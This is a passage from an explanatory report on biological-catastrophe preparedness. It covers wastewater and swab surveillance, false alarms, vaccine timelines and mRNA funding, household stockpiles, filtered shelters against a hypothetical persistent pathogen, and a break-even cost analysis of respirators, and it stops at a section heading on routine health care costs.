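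The study's summary recommends different numbers: 145 billion short reads a day from wastewater at ten international airports and 16 million long reads a day from 10,000 swab volunteers. The difference matters most for the swabs. With 16 million reads instead of 515 million, the disease would have to be 32 times as common before it triggered an alarm. Reaching that level would take another eight days, leaving about one day before half the population was infected.

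The cost estimates correspond to the larger swab figure and the smaller wastewater figure. They are about $131 million a year for wastewater and $129 million for swabs, or roughly 76 cents per American combined. Sequencing makes up about half of each total, and its price has been falling. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a research group that is now part of SecureBio, has reported paying less than $1,000 per billion read pairs, an eighth of its estimate two years earlier.

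The wastewater estimate is probably optimistic because it assumes the pathogen would be as plentiful in sewage as the COVID-19 virus, which people seem to shed in larger amounts than other respiratory viruses. If they shed a tenth as much of the new pathogen, the alarm would come about five days later. Testing airplane waste might also be slow to detect an outbreak that began inside the United States, which is one reason to add swabs. Neither method would reliably detect a disease that spreads mainly through blood or sex.

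Even a system that worked perfectly would detect the disease only after 3.4 million Americans had caught it, far too late to contain it. Officials would instead respond to the alarm by handing out respirators and ordering people to stay home, and they would have about nine days to do so.

### Detection systems in 2026

The United States already collects many of the samples such a system would need, but mostly tests them for familiar diseases. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) reports that CDC spent about $360 million a year from fiscal year 2020 to 2025 on programs that reached 1,500 sites and about 45 percent of the population. Funding fell to about $155 million in 2026, and the president has requested $70 million for 2027. Senators from both parties introduced a bill in March to expand wastewater monitoring, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater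 surveillance funding drying up* (2026).

At some airports, arriving travelers can volunteer nasal swabs. CDC (2026) announced in January that the program had passed one million participants, or roughly 600 a day since 2021, compared with the 10,000 a day in RAND's plan. Laboratories pool the swabs, test them by PCR for chosen pathogens and sequence only the positives, according to *US Air Travel Biosurveillance Program Surpasses 1 Million Participants* (2026). CDC treats airplane wastewater in much the same way, so both methods could miss a virus that nobody thought to look for.

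The closest thing to RAND's proposal is CASPER, a network of university, government and private laboratories that sequences city wastewater without choosing target pathogens in advance. By March 2026 it had published 1.3 trillion reads, according to SecureBio (2026), a member of the network. RAND's wastewater system would produce that many every two weeks. CASPER once detected a single measles case in an area of more than a million people, though SecureBio points out that nobody has counted the cases it missed. Its fastest warning took seven days from sample to health department. RAND assumes two days, and the silent disease would grow almost ninefold in the extra five.

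SecureBio hopes to cut the delay to five days and, with much more money, to three. Language models already check the flagged sequences first, which has reduced the work for human reviewers by about 80 percent. SecureBio also collects swabs in Boston, but its total of 16,000 is less than two days' worth under RAND's plan.

Britain is building its detection system around hospital patients. UKHSA, the national health security agency, is piloting a program that combines anonymous data from hospital laboratories that already use metagenomic sequencing for diagnosis. Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust's *Respiratory Metagenomics Expansion Programme* (2025) is due to extend this testing to 30 hospital sites. Because the testing directly benefits patients, hospitals have a reason to keep paying for it. But hospitals see only people who are ill, so this design would be better at finding a new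 pneumonia than an infection that spreads without symptoms.

Sick patients may provide enough warning of many outbreaks. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) modeled three ways of finding a new disease in a deployed military force: continuous environmental sampling, wearable sensors, and sequencing samples from people with symptoms. Environmental sampling was fastest against a virus like the original COVID-19 strain, but its lead shrank when the disease spread very easily or when most infected people soon fell ill. Such metagenomic surveillance is therefore most useful against diseases that cause symptoms late or in few people. The paper recommends a small trial deployment because the method's real-world performance is very uncertain.

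### False alarms

In 2025 a contractor sequencing American wastewater found pieces of the COVID-19 virus alongside what looked like synthetic genetic material, and said it could not rule out something malicious. Health officials received the report just before a holiday weekend, and it was full of jargon and left out how the sample had been collected. Experts needed several days to establish that the material was laboratory contamination, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026).

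Sewage monitoring can correctly identify a virus and still give a false impression of the danger. In 2024 several cities found H5 bird flu in their sewage and searched for human cases, but the virus had come from milk plants and the washing of farm vehicles. During the 2026 World Cup, the company Biobot monitored sewage from 14 sites with a panel of more than 3,000 viruses and found rubella at one site, at a constant level. Matus and Harrison explain in *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (2026) that the sequence matched a vaccine or laboratory strain and that a facility in the area made rubella products. They could not confirm the source because there was no validated wastewater PCR test for rubella.

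False alarms would be frequent in a large system. Adalja and colleagues suggest that twice-weekly metagenomic testing at 1,000 sewage sites might cost $52 million a year, based on a price of $500 a sample in Houston. That is 104,000 samples a year, so if one in 10,000 gave a serious false alarm, officials would face about ten a year. If a real attack happened once in 50 years, there would be about 500 false alarms for each real one. Officials would soon learn to ignore the system, as Israelis might have ignored sirens that sounded every month without an attack.

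BioWatch, a federal program that has sampled city air for biological agents since 2003, lost the trust of state and local officials because of false positives. It also lacked agreed rules for responding. Setting a higher threshold would reduce false alarms but delay real ones. Tests can also miss real cases. The American Hospital Association (2026) summarizes a CDC report that wastewater surveillance missed one of two measles cases in Wisconsin in February. The missed case involved a strain that accounted for 5 to 10 percent of American cases the year before.

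### Who may act on a signal?

No American official has clear authority over the whole process, from detecting an unusual genetic sequence to mounting a national response. States hold most of the power to close businesses and isolate people, while the federal government controls the borders and much of the money for surveillance. GAO convened 18 experts who wanted a single leadership group to direct surveillance across federal agencies. Some results also don't reach the people who would need them. For example, Adalja and colleagues found that data from airport screening did not always go to the nearest city.

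The Johns Hopkins center recommends sorting signals into levels of concern and setting rules for each level on whom to notify, who may act and how quickly. The location of a detection matters as much as the genetic sequence detected. Anthrax in the sewage of Uvalde, Texas, is unsurprising because the bacterium lives in the soil there, whereas a detection of Nipah virus in Nashville would most likely be a laboratory error and call for a retest.

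Early steps can be cheap and easy to reverse. A laboratory director could order a retest the same day without asking anyone. If a second sample, from another site and another laboratory, were also positive, a state could warn hospitals and move respirators to workplaces. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund with automatic emergency payments, so that states would not have to wait for Congress. It is much harder to make a stay-at-home order automatic. Officials would normally want proof that the disease was dangerous, but with a silent disease that proof might arrive months too late for the order to help.

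### The 100 Days Mission

CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, wants a vaccine to be ready for first authorization and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognizing a new pandemic threat. The G7 governments backed this 100 Days Mission in 2021. The 100 days start when the threat is recognized, so a faster vaccine cannot make up for weeks in which the disease went unnoticed.

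COVID-19 vaccines were developed faster than any vaccines before them. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine sequence two days later. The first volunteer received an injection 65 days after the genome was published. Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first to pass a large trial, 326 days after publication. Four fifths of that time came after the first injection. Even this speed depended on luck, because researchers had spent years studying the spike protein of related coronaviruses and knew how to stabilize it for a vaccine.

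Much of the work on a vaccine can happen before an outbreak. CEPI wants prototype vaccines for the roughly 25 virus families known to infect people, so that developers would only have to adapt one to a new virus. Regulators can approve a trial plan in advance and review results as they arrive. Companies can begin production before they know whether the vaccine works, as they did in 2020 with government money.

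Vaccine trials can go only as fast as the human body responds. Pfizer gave its two doses three weeks apart, and the FDA then wanted a median of two months' follow-up to look for side effects. Together these take about 81 days, leaving 19 days of a 100-day schedule for everything else. A vaccine ready in 100 days would have to be given to the people in most danger based on antibody levels and the safety record of similar vaccines, while a larger trial continued. If the outbreak came from an unfamiliar virus family, scientists might not know which antibodies protect people.

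### How much time can AI save?

AI has improved the design of vaccines and antibodies. When the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus escaped an antibody drug, a team led by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used machine learning and supercomputers to choose 376 redesigned versions from an enormous number of possibilities. Laboratory tests found one that worked against Omicron, according to the team's 2024 paper in *Nature*. In a Stanford study published in 2025, a team of AI agents designed 92 small antibody fragments, two of which bound better to recent variants of the virus. The share of designed proteins that work has risen sharply since 2022, which should also help drug developers.

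But Moderna designed its vaccine in two days without today's AI, so instant design would have saved less than 1 percent of the 326 days. AI could save more time with an unfamiliar virus, by identifying a workable target that scientists might otherwise need months to find, or by making the first candidate less likely to fail in trials. Kaelber describes a company that used AI to redesign a harmless virus to carry gene therapy into the brain. He thinks its most expensive steps were probably manufacturing and animal testing, which AI does not remove.

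Antibody drugs protect people almost at once, which is an advantage in an emergency, but they are much harder to supply than vaccines. The first dose of AstraZeneca's preventive COVID-19 antibodies was 300 milligrams, 10,000 times the 30 micrograms of mRNA in a dose of Pfizer's vaccine. Antibodies might protect ambulance crews and hospital staff long before there is enough vaccine for everyone.

### Making and delivering the doses

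Pfizer planned to make 100 million doses in 2020 but halved that target, partly because suppliers could not provide enough raw materials in time. At two doses each, 50 million doses were enough for 25 million people worldwide. Factories also have to fill vials and test each batch for sterility, and a standard sterility test takes 14 days because technicians must wait to see whether microbes grow.

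RAND's plan allows 30 days to supply everyone in the United States after the vaccine is ready. Giving each person one dose in that time would take more than 11 million injections a day. In April 2021, at the height of the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, Americans received about 3.4 million a day. At that rate, one dose for everyone would take 100 days, and two would take 200. Two doses for RAND's 16 million vital workers would take less than ten days of injections, not counting the wait between doses, so it would make sense to start with them. Everyone else would have to rely on respirators, clean air or staying home for months longer.

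### The retreat from mRNA

Messenger RNA vaccines are the best candidates for a 100-day timetable because a factory can switch to a new disease by changing the genetic sequence and keeping most of the process. The US government has nevertheless withdrawn much of its support for them. In May 2025 HHS canceled an award to Moderna of up to $590 million for pandemic influenza vaccines. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth almost $500 million. The administration's 2026 budget proposal would also have cut BARDA, the federal office that funds emergency vaccines and drugs, by about 36 percent.

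Health Secretary Kennedy argued that mRNA vaccines do not protect well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. Protection against infection did fade as the COVID-19 virus changed, but in the original trial the Pfizer vaccine prevented 95 percent of symptomatic cases. Protection that strong would be very valuable in the first months of a lethal outbreak, even if it later weakened.

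HHS has put money into vaccines made from whole, killed viruses instead. These can reach trials quickly. Chinese companies began testing theirs in April 2020, about a month after Moderna. But manufacturers must first grow large amounts of the virus, which is slow and, if the virus is deadly, dangerous for workers.

Other funders have replaced only part of the American money. In December 2025 CEPI offered Moderna up to $54.3 million, less than a tenth of the canceled award, for a late-stage trial of its bird flu vaccine. In January 2026 Moderna's chief executive said the company did not plan new late-stage trials of vaccines for infectious diseases, citing opposition in the United States. The damage to emergency capacity is hard to measure, but factories and trained staff are easier to keep ready when they have ordinary products to make.

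### What detection and vaccines ask of the public

Wastewater monitoring covers everyone connected to a monitored sewer and requires almost nothing of them. Swab testing needs volunteers, and GAO's experts warned in CIDRAP's *GAO to HHS* that people who distrust health agencies may decline, leaving gaps in the data. Trust could also become a problem for wastewater monitoring, because metagenomic sequencing picks up human DNA and can reveal how common HIV or drug use is in a neighborhood. Adalja and colleagues therefore want rules on who may keep and use the data.

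Vaccination depends on people agreeing to it, and the speed of a vaccine's development can make them hesitate. In Pew polls, the share of Americans who would take a COVID-19 vaccine fell from 72 percent in May 2020 to 51 percent in September, before any large trial had shown whether a vaccine worked. Visible deaths and, for some people, employers' requirements helped raise uptake. By May 2023, 81 percent had received at least one dose, but only 17 percent had taken the updated booster. During the 1976 swine flu campaign, there was no epidemic to persuade people to get vaccinated.

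Vaccination against a silent disease would face the same difficulty. Officials would be offering healthy people a vaccine with a few weeks of safety data, against an infection that had not yet made anyone ill. Health workers refused smallpox vaccine in 2003 even though they knew what smallpox did. Officials would have little evidence to show beyond the sequences and test results, and would need independent laboratories, preferably in several countries, to confirm them publicly.

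## Home supplies and filtered shelters

Until a vaccine reached them, most people's main protection in a severe outbreak would be their own home. When a disease spreads from person to person, staying in with stored food keeps people away from anyone outside who might infect them. Pathogens in the outdoor air, such as an anthrax cloud or an organism that grows in the environment, can still enter the home, and filtering the incoming air protects against them. This filtering does not stop a sick relative from infecting the rest of the household.

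### Staying in for months

In RAND's plan for a fast-spreading disease, everyone except vital workers stays home for 130 days. At 2,000 calories a day each, a family of four would eat the equivalent of about 300 kilograms of dry rice. Few families have the money or space to store that much, so nearly everyone would depend on deliveries. Bringing food once a week to each of the roughly 130 million households in the United States would require about 19 million deliveries a day, or 190,000 drivers making 100 stops each.

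Water and electricity would probably keep running as long as the people who supply them stayed well. Households would need fewer candles than in a blackout, but more food, regular medicines and infant formula. They would also need a way to consult a doctor remotely.

Many people would also need money. Thomas and colleagues call household finances an underappreciated barrier to preparedness, because many families have few savings and cannot afford a reserve of food. People who lose their wages after a week at home will look for work, whatever officials advise. If 80 million Americans were neither vital workers nor able to work from home, paying each of them $500 a week for 130 days would cost about $740 billion. That is roughly 400 times RAND's estimate for respirators and air cleaners, so a government that budgets only for equipment would leave out most of the cost.

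Some people can't manage alone even with food and money. They may need someone to wash them, feed them or give them medicine. A caregiver who visits six homes a day could carry an infection from one to the next, so caregivers would need the same respirators as hospital staff, with filters for exhaled air.

Vital workers would also go home every evening. If they live in households of average size, about 40 million people, or one American in eight, are vital workers or live with one. These households would need a separate bedroom for the worker, masks indoors, or somewhere else for the worker to sleep.

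### Three days or one week

Official advice covers a much shorter period. The European Commission's *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) set a goal of at least 72 hours of self-sufficiency, on the grounds that the first days of an extreme disruption are the most critical. The Commission issued detailed guidance in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils crisis-preparedness plan, urges schools to teach emergency survival skills* (2026). The guidance covers emergency supplies, "grab bags" and planning for people with disabilities, and is meant to help people cope while the authorities organize help.

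Far more people know about such advice than follow it. Almost 95 percent of Danes surveyed for DSK, a grocers' association, knew that the authorities recommend preparing for a crisis. In a separate Danish survey, YouGov's *Prepping* (2025), about 60 percent had taken at least one concrete step at home. Across the EU, 29 percent of people stockpile food and drink and 20 percent keep emergency water, according to PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk awareness and preparedness of the EU population*.

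Sweden asks people to keep a week's supplies and has the best evidence on how they respond. In late 2024 its civil contingencies agency, MSB, sent every household a new edition of the brochure *If Crisis or War Comes*. About 2,000 people answered MSB's follow-up survey, *Undersökning visar* (2025). Of these, 64 percent had looked at the brochure's contents and 43 percent said they were already prepared for at least a week. Sixty-three percent planned to do more, up from 57 percent before the mailing.

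In MSB's earlier survey, *Bra grund för människors försvarsvilja visar undersökning*, 37 percent had said they could manage for a week. The brochure may have contributed to the increase, but different polling firms did the two surveys, and fear of war had also grown. The new edition worried 39 percent of recipients, compared with 24 percent for the 2018 edition. But 82 percent approved of sending households a printed brochure, so the worry does not seem to have turned people against it.

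Origo Group's *Hemberedskap 2025* (2025), a survey of 8,108 people for the Swedish Food Agency, found that 61 percent had enough food for a week but only 36 percent had enough to drink. Only 48 percent knew that the authorities recommend a week's supply, so some people had enough food without knowing the advice, presumably because an ordinary freezer and pantry hold that much. The food figure is more relevant in an epidemic, because the taps should still work.

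Tenants had the smallest stocks of most foods, and people in apartments were less likely to have a way to cook without electricity. Eriksson and Denk (2024) found in *Medborgarengagemang i hemberedskap i kampanj- och kristider* that Swedish preparedness campaigns engaged mostly the people already thought best able to cope without help. Örebro University adds in its summary of the study that these divides may be deepening. A campaign can therefore raise average preparedness while hardly reaching the people who most need supplies.

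Indifference is only part of the explanation. In Origo Group's survey, people who have a disability or get help at home were among the most likely to have looked for information, and people with disabilities worried more than others about food and water. They may need practical help more than they need more information. A citizens' panel convened by the European Commission (2026) asked for household brochures, door-to-door visits, and more support for poor and disabled people. The visits are probably more promising than the brochures, since in-person reminders worked much better than text messages in the Bangladeshi mask trial.

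### What a small reserve can do

Three days is about 2 percent of RAND's 130 days, and Sweden's week is about 5 percent. Thomas and colleagues recommend 14 days for Americans, or 11 percent. They were planning for long infrastructure failures, but two weeks of supplies would also be valuable at the start of an epidemic.

Households with two weeks of food could stop going to shops immediately, while officials equipped delivery workers and organized routes. If infections doubled every 3.43 days, they would grow about 17-fold in those two weeks, making shopping far more dangerous at the end than at the beginning. Households would need to store the food before the alarm was raised, because if everyone tried to buy two weeks of food on the same day, shops would run out and the lines could spread the disease.

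Sharing could help some of those who ran out. In Origo Group's survey, 68 percent said they would turn to family if they had no food or water left, and 59 percent said they would turn to friends or neighbors. During an epidemic, those helping would have to leave food on the doorstep rather than share a meal.

### How filtered air protects a home

In a positive-pressure shelter, a fan draws outdoor air in through a fine filter. This keeps the pressure slightly higher indoors, so air flows out through the cracks around windows and pipes. Israel's sealed rooms had no such fan, and outdoor air slowly leaked in. People enter a positive-pressure shelter through an air lock, a small space between two doors, where they clean the air and their clothing before opening the inner door.

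The shelter works only while the fan runs. A 100-watt fan uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, which a home battery could supply for a few days but not for months. If the power failed, the occupants would have to keep breathing the same air or let in unfiltered air. Four people asleep in a closed 20-cubic-meter tent would raise the carbon dioxide level by about 0.3 percentage points an hour. After ten hours the level would reach 3 percent, enough to cause headaches and labored breathing.

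### RAND's persistent pathogen

Patel and colleagues designed shelters for a pathogen that multiplies outdoors and contaminates air, water and surfaces. Their main example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Scientists fear that natural predators and immune systems would not stop these bacteria, which could then spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants.

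The researchers assume that treatments would take at least a year, and that outdoor air would contain an average of 10,000 live pathogens per cubic meter during that time. An unprotected person breathing one cubic meter an hour would inhale about 88 million pathogens in a year. Because the researchers also assume that a single pathogen can infect someone, shelters and respirators together would have to reduce exposure by a factor of about 100 million. A good reusable respirator reduces it by a factor of 200.

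These numbers are very uncertain. The average is a rough guess, and the researchers describe the final concentration, a million per cubic meter, as an extreme upper bound. If the concentration did reach that level and treatments came late, each extra month would add roughly eight times the exposure of the first year, so a shelter that was adequate for a year could soon become inadequate.

RAND proposes two shelter designs. The first is for important personnel, such as those in the national chain of command. Builders would seal a warehouse or gymnasium, supply it with air through two high-efficiency filters in a row, and put tents with their own filters inside. Occupants would wear respirators while working in the main space and take them off in the tents to eat and sleep. The second design is a cheaper kit for houses, with sealing materials, a ventilation unit that fits in a doorframe, and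 a tent for one room, possibly adapted from a military room liner. The researchers expect the kit to be less reliable but use the same performance figures for both designs.

Some biosecurity advocates hope that people could improvise shelters from fans and household materials within two weeks. They aim for a protection factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Such shelters could be very useful if the air were much less contaminated than RAND assumes. At the average contamination level RAND assumes, someone in even the best of these shelters would inhale a pathogen about every ten hours.

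### Leaks, doors and work outside

RAND's calculation depends heavily on air leaking only outward. Its formula for a well-mixed space is:

indoor concentration ÷ outdoor concentration = (supply × share passing the filters + leakage) ÷ (supply + leakage + indoor cleaning)

RAND assumes that the fan supplies one air change per hour, indoor cleaning is equivalent to another, and no outside air leaks in. It also assumes that one particle in 100 million passes both filters. The concentration indoors is then one 200-millionth of the concentration outdoors, a protection factor of 200 million. If inward leakage were just 0.001 air changes per hour, a thousandth of the fan's supply, the protection factor would drop to about 2,000.

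Many ordinary houses would leak more than that. The Passivhaus standard for energy-efficient homes allows 0.6 air changes an hour at a test pressure of 50 pascals. If an older house leaks ten times as much, a fan supplying one air change an hour would raise the pressure inside by only about 3 pascals, by the usual formula for air leakage. A breeze of 5 meters a second can put about 10 pascals of pressure on the windward wall, enough to force unfiltered air in through it. The household would need a stronger fan, much better sealing or a smaller shelter inside the house.

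Pathogens can also enter when someone comes in through the door. If this lets one cubic meter of outdoor air, containing 10,000 pathogens, into a 300-cubic-meter house, each person inside without a respirator would inhale about 17 pathogens before the air cleared, assuming RAND's rates of ventilation and cleaning. Respirators with a protection factor of 200 would reduce this to less than a tenth of a pathogen, but a dozen such entries a year would use up the annual allowance of one pathogen. These figures exclude anything carried in on clothing or food.

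Vital workers would be the hardest to protect, but without people who can work outside, the shelters would eventually lose power and food. RAND expects these workers to spend about four hours a day outdoors, where someone in a half-mask with a protection factor of 200 would inhale a pathogen every 72 seconds. By the study's formula, they would need a factor of at least 14.6 million (the study gives 43.8 million, which would be correct for 12 hours a day). Patel and colleagues doubt that any filtering respirator could achieve this and suggest gastight suits with their own air supply, but they have no estimate of how well the suits would work in practice.

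### What remains untested

In 2025 Patel and colleagues knew of no structure that anyone had tested to this standard, and no published test from 2026 appears to have changed that. Such strong protection is hard to measure. If testers surrounded a shelter with 10 million harmless particles per cubic meter, a protection factor of 100 million would leave one particle in every ten cubic meters of air inside, and ordinary dust could easily hide it.

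How well the filters would work is also uncertain. Engineers usually assume that a second filter removes the same share of particles as the first, but research at Los Alamos in the 1970s suggested that it removes a smaller share. If the second filter removed only 99 percent of what reached it, instead of 99.99 percent, the shelter would let in 100 times as many pathogens. Tests of military shelters might provide useful evidence, but many of the results are not public.

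Sealed food and water stored before the release would be safe, and people could boil water or cook food that might be contaminated. Patel and colleagues did not study these methods in detail and are not confident that they would be enough. A pathogen that killed crops and livestock could also make food scarce. Pests might carry contamination indoors, and the occupants would need to dispose of their waste safely.

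Nobody knows how ordinary families would cope with a year in such a shelter. David Vetter, an American boy born without a working immune system, lived in sterile enclosures for most of his twelve years. His case shows that long confinement behind filters is possible, but he had a hospital and a healthy society to support him.

### Cheap insurance or a distraction?

Supporters of filtered shelters see research on them as a low-cost precaution. RAND suggests a one-month review of existing military data, followed by a six-month research project costing tens of millions of dollars. The same shelter could protect against many airborne organisms. Some of the work would also have everyday uses, since a well-sealed home with good filters keeps out wildfire smoke.

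Skeptics can reply that the scenario combines an organism that does not exist with a near-worst-case guess about how it would spread. Preventing anyone from creating mirror bacteria would also protect crops, wildlife and people without shelters. These are convincing reasons not to buy kits for everyone now. At $1,000 each, a guess that may be low, kits for 130 million homes would cost $130 billion, and RAND doubts that the country could stockpile all the materials. The case against a small research program is weaker, because prevention would have to succeed in every capable laboratory, and a shelter design would still be useful if prevention failed once.

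Unequal access is harder to dismiss. RAND proposes protecting national leaders and the workers they depend on first, so that someone can direct the response. Among everyone else, owners of detached houses would have an advantage over tenants in apartments, who share walls, ducts and corridors with their neighbors. Family fallout shelters favored homeowners in much the same way. A fair program would have to develop designs for apartment blocks from the beginning and pay for shelters for people who could not afford them.

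Before spending on mass production, a government could test the kits with harmless particles on windy days in a few dozen ordinary houses and apartments. If outdoor air still leaked in after careful sealing, the cheap design would have to be substantially changed or abandoned.

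## What preparedness costs and when it pays

Nobody knows the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack, so governments cannot calculate the expected benefit of preparing for one. They can still work out how likely an attack would have to be for a particular measure to be worth its cost. Two people who disagree about the likelihood may then agree about the measure, because their estimates may both be above that threshold or both below it.

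### The break-even probability

Suppose a catastrophe has a yearly chance p, and a measure could avert a loss L if it worked perfectly and all the intended people used it. In practice, it averts only a share e of that loss among the people who use it (its effectiveness), and only a share u of the intended people use it (uptake). On average, it then averts p × L × e × u a year. The measure pays if this is more than its yearly cost, C. Setting the two equal gives:

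break-even probability = C ÷ (L × e × u)

RAND's lower estimate of the cost of respirators and air cleaners for vital workers is $900 million. If the government replaced everything every five years, it would spend $180 million a year, not counting storage and training. If, purely for illustration, the equipment could avert up to $400 billion of loss, but was half as effective as hoped and only half the workers used it properly, it would avert $100 billion. The spending would then break even if the chance of such a catastrophe were 0.18 percent a year, or about once in 560 years. If only a quarter of the workers used the equipment properly, the benefit would halve and the break-even chance would double to 0.36 percent.

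Other assumptions move the answer much further. The inputs below are all illustrative:

| Yearly cost | $10 billion averted | $50 billion averted | $100 billion averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million (equipment lasts ten years) | 0.9% | 0.18% | 0.09% |
| $180 million (equipment lasts five years) | 1.8% | 0.36% | 0.18% |
| $740 million (five years, plus training) | 7.4% | 1.5% | 0.74% |

The last row adds one hour of paid training a year for each of the 16 million workers, at $35 an hour. This training costs three times as much as the equipment. Planners who compare only purchase prices can easily miss such expenses, as Israel found when maintaining its gas masks threatened to cost several times as much as finishing their distribution.

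Multiplying by uptake is also too simple for a contagious disease. In the example at the beginning of this history, 60 percent uptake was enough to make an outbreak shrink. At 50 percent, each case would lead to 1.1 new ones and the outbreak would grow. The last ten percentage points could therefore avert most of the loss, although they account for only a sixth of the benefit in the formula. A better method is to estimate the averted loss separately for each level of uptake.

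### How much is there to lose?

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an April 2022 estimate by the International Monetary Fund, partly a forecast, that COVID-19 would cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so a proportionate share of the loss would be about $3.5 trillion. Preventing about 3 percent of that would save $100 billion.

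Lost output does not include the value of the lives lost. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules. At $10 million each, the roughly 1.2 million American deaths from COVID-19 add $12 trillion, more than three times the lost output. At that rate, $100 billion equals the value of preventing 10,000 deaths, less than 1 percent of those deaths.

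This makes $100 billion seem a modest target for a pandemic as bad as COVID-19, but it does not show that respirators for vital workers would reach it. Much of the lost output came from people staying home, by choice or by order, and giving respirators to nurses and power plant operators would not have reopened restaurants. The respirators would matter more in a deadlier epidemic, when the water supply might fail without them.

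### Disposable, reusable and powered respirators

The cost of a measure also depends on which version a government buys. In *Comparative Cost of Stockpiling Various Types of Respiratory Protective Devices*, Baracco and Eisert (2015) calculated how many respirators health care organizations would need in an influenza pandemic and spread the cost of buying and storing them over their shelf life. Reusable half-masks were the cheapest. Disposable N95s cost more, partly because they take up so much space, although making each one last longer would narrow the gap. Powered respirators were so much more expensive that Baracco and Eisert recommended against stockpiling them.

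They thought a mixture of N95s and reusable masks would suit most health care organizations. An earlier hospital plan, *Stockpiling Supplies for the Next Influenza Pandemic*, suggests how to divide them among staff. The planners assumed that relying on N95s alone would be prohibitively expensive or impossible in a global shortage. They assigned reusable masks, with three sets of filters each, to staff exposed for long periods, such as doctors, nurses and some housekeepers, and estimated that a hospital would need about 1,000 masks for every 50,000 patients it served.

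According to *OSHA proposes a formula for pandemic stockpiles*, federal guidance proposed in 2008 put the cost of protecting one health worker through a pandemic at about $240 for 480 disposable respirators, or $40 for one reusable respirator and three filters. At those prices, the reusable respirator costs as much as 80 disposables, which a worker using four per shift would go through in 20 shifts. Reusables therefore save money in a long epidemic, but not for a worker who needs protection once a month. N95s now cost about a dollar, and RAND assumes $25 to $50 for a reusable respirator, so the savings from reusables are probably at least as large today.

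Powered respirators are still expensive. *Aerosol-generating otolaryngology procedures and the need for enhanced PPE*, a 2020 review, puts the price at about $1,400, compared with less than $100 for a reusable mask. If 5 percent of vital workers, or 800,000 people, needed a powered model because of beards or failed fit tests, the respirators would cost $1.1 billion, more than everything else in RAND's cheaper plan. Simpler designs might lower the cost. *A Personal Respirator to Improve Protection for Healthcare Workers Treating COVID-19 (PeRSo)* reports that certified devices typically cost £600 to £1,100, while a manufacturer offered the British model it describes for £225 in volume. At about $300 each, respirators for the same 800,000 workers would cost $240 million.

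Respirators can also save money once an epidemic has begun. A 2024 model of public hospitals in India, *Cost-effectiveness analysis of surgical masks, N95 masks compared to wearing no mask*, estimated that COVID-19 would cost about $124,000 a year for every 10,000 health workers in surgical masks and $60,000 for every 10,000 in N95s, with deaths falling from 3.9 to 1.2. But a government stockpiling masks has to multiply any such saving by the chance that an epidemic comes before they expire.

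The results of these models are more precise than the evidence behind them justifies. *Review of economic evaluations of mask and respirator use* (2015) found mostly favorable results, but only one of the seven studies it covered used clinical evidence of how well the masks worked. The price comparisons are therefore more reliable than the estimates of infections prevented.

### Benefits in ordinary years

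Equipment that people also use in ordinary times provides a benefit even if no catastrophe comes. If that benefit is worth B a year, the break-even probability becomes (C − B) ÷ (L × e × u). When B equals C, this probability is zero, and the decision to buy the equipment no longer depends on estimating the chance of an attack.

The RAND equipment would cost $180 million a year, or $11.25 per worker. If a missed working day costs an employer $250, the equipment would pay for itself by preventing one sick day a year for every 22 workers. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of N95 respirators and medical masks to protect healthcare workers* lists fewer staff absences and fewer infections among vulnerable patients as savings in hospitals. However, the British trial of air filters in nursing homes found no reduction in winter infections, so employers should not count on this saving until someone has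 measured it.

Respirators also have everyday uses, such as protecting outdoor workers from wildfire smoke and protecting people from dust as they clean up after a fire or building collapse. The same filters do not stop most gases, so a chemical leak would require different cartridges, which fit many of the same masks. Respirators provide these benefits only if they are taken out of storage, and filters that workers use have to be replaced sooner, so a plan that counts the benefits should also count the extra filters.

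Some of the benefit goes to people who paid nothing. If respirators keep a power plant running, the company keeps its revenue, and its customers keep their heat, refrigerators and hospitals. If the company receives only a tenth of the total benefit, its break-even chance is 1.8 percent a year, ten times the figure for the country as a whole. A sensible company might therefore refuse to buy respirators that are worth their cost to the public, even if it agreed with the government about the danger. This is a good argument for subsidies or a legal requirement like Finland's for shelters.

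### Invented probabilities and enormous losses

One objection to the break-even method is that it still relies on guesswork. Officials no longer have to state the chance of an attack, but they still have to decide whether it is above 0.18 percent, and no one can reliably tell 0.1 percent from 0.5 percent. The loss averted is just as uncertain. The estimates also often come from people who would spend the money. In *USANCA's Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense*, Al Mauroni (2026), who writes about weapons policy, accuses some officials and think tanks of exaggerating biological threats to gain importance or funding.

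Since 1918, two natural respiratory pandemics, the influenza of that year and COVID-19, have each killed more than half a million Americans. That suggests about a 1.8 percent chance of such a pandemic each year, a very rough estimate from two events, but one based on the historical record. At that rate, equipment costing $180 million a year would pay for itself if it averted $10 billion in losses in each such pandemic. With the hour of training included, it would have to avert about $41 billion. A government could reasonably buy respirators on this basis even if it assumed there was no chance of an AI-assisted attack. It could not justify RAND's filtered shelters this way, because no natural outbreak has ever filled the outdoor air with lethal bacteria.

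Very large losses cause a different problem, because they make almost any proposal look worthwhile. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. A $180 million program that averted 1 percent of that loss would pay for itself even if the catastrophe were expected once in 190,000 years. A useless program would pass the same test if its supporters claimed a 1 percent effect. The effectiveness figure deserves the most suspicion, because protection usually works worst in the worst cases. A respirator that workers take off for 10 percent of the day may be adequate against influenza and nearly worthless against RAND's fast-spreading pathogen. Officials can also compare programs aimed at the same catastrophe with each other, since the size of the loss then cancels out and only cost and effectiveness matter.

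### Money taken from routine health care

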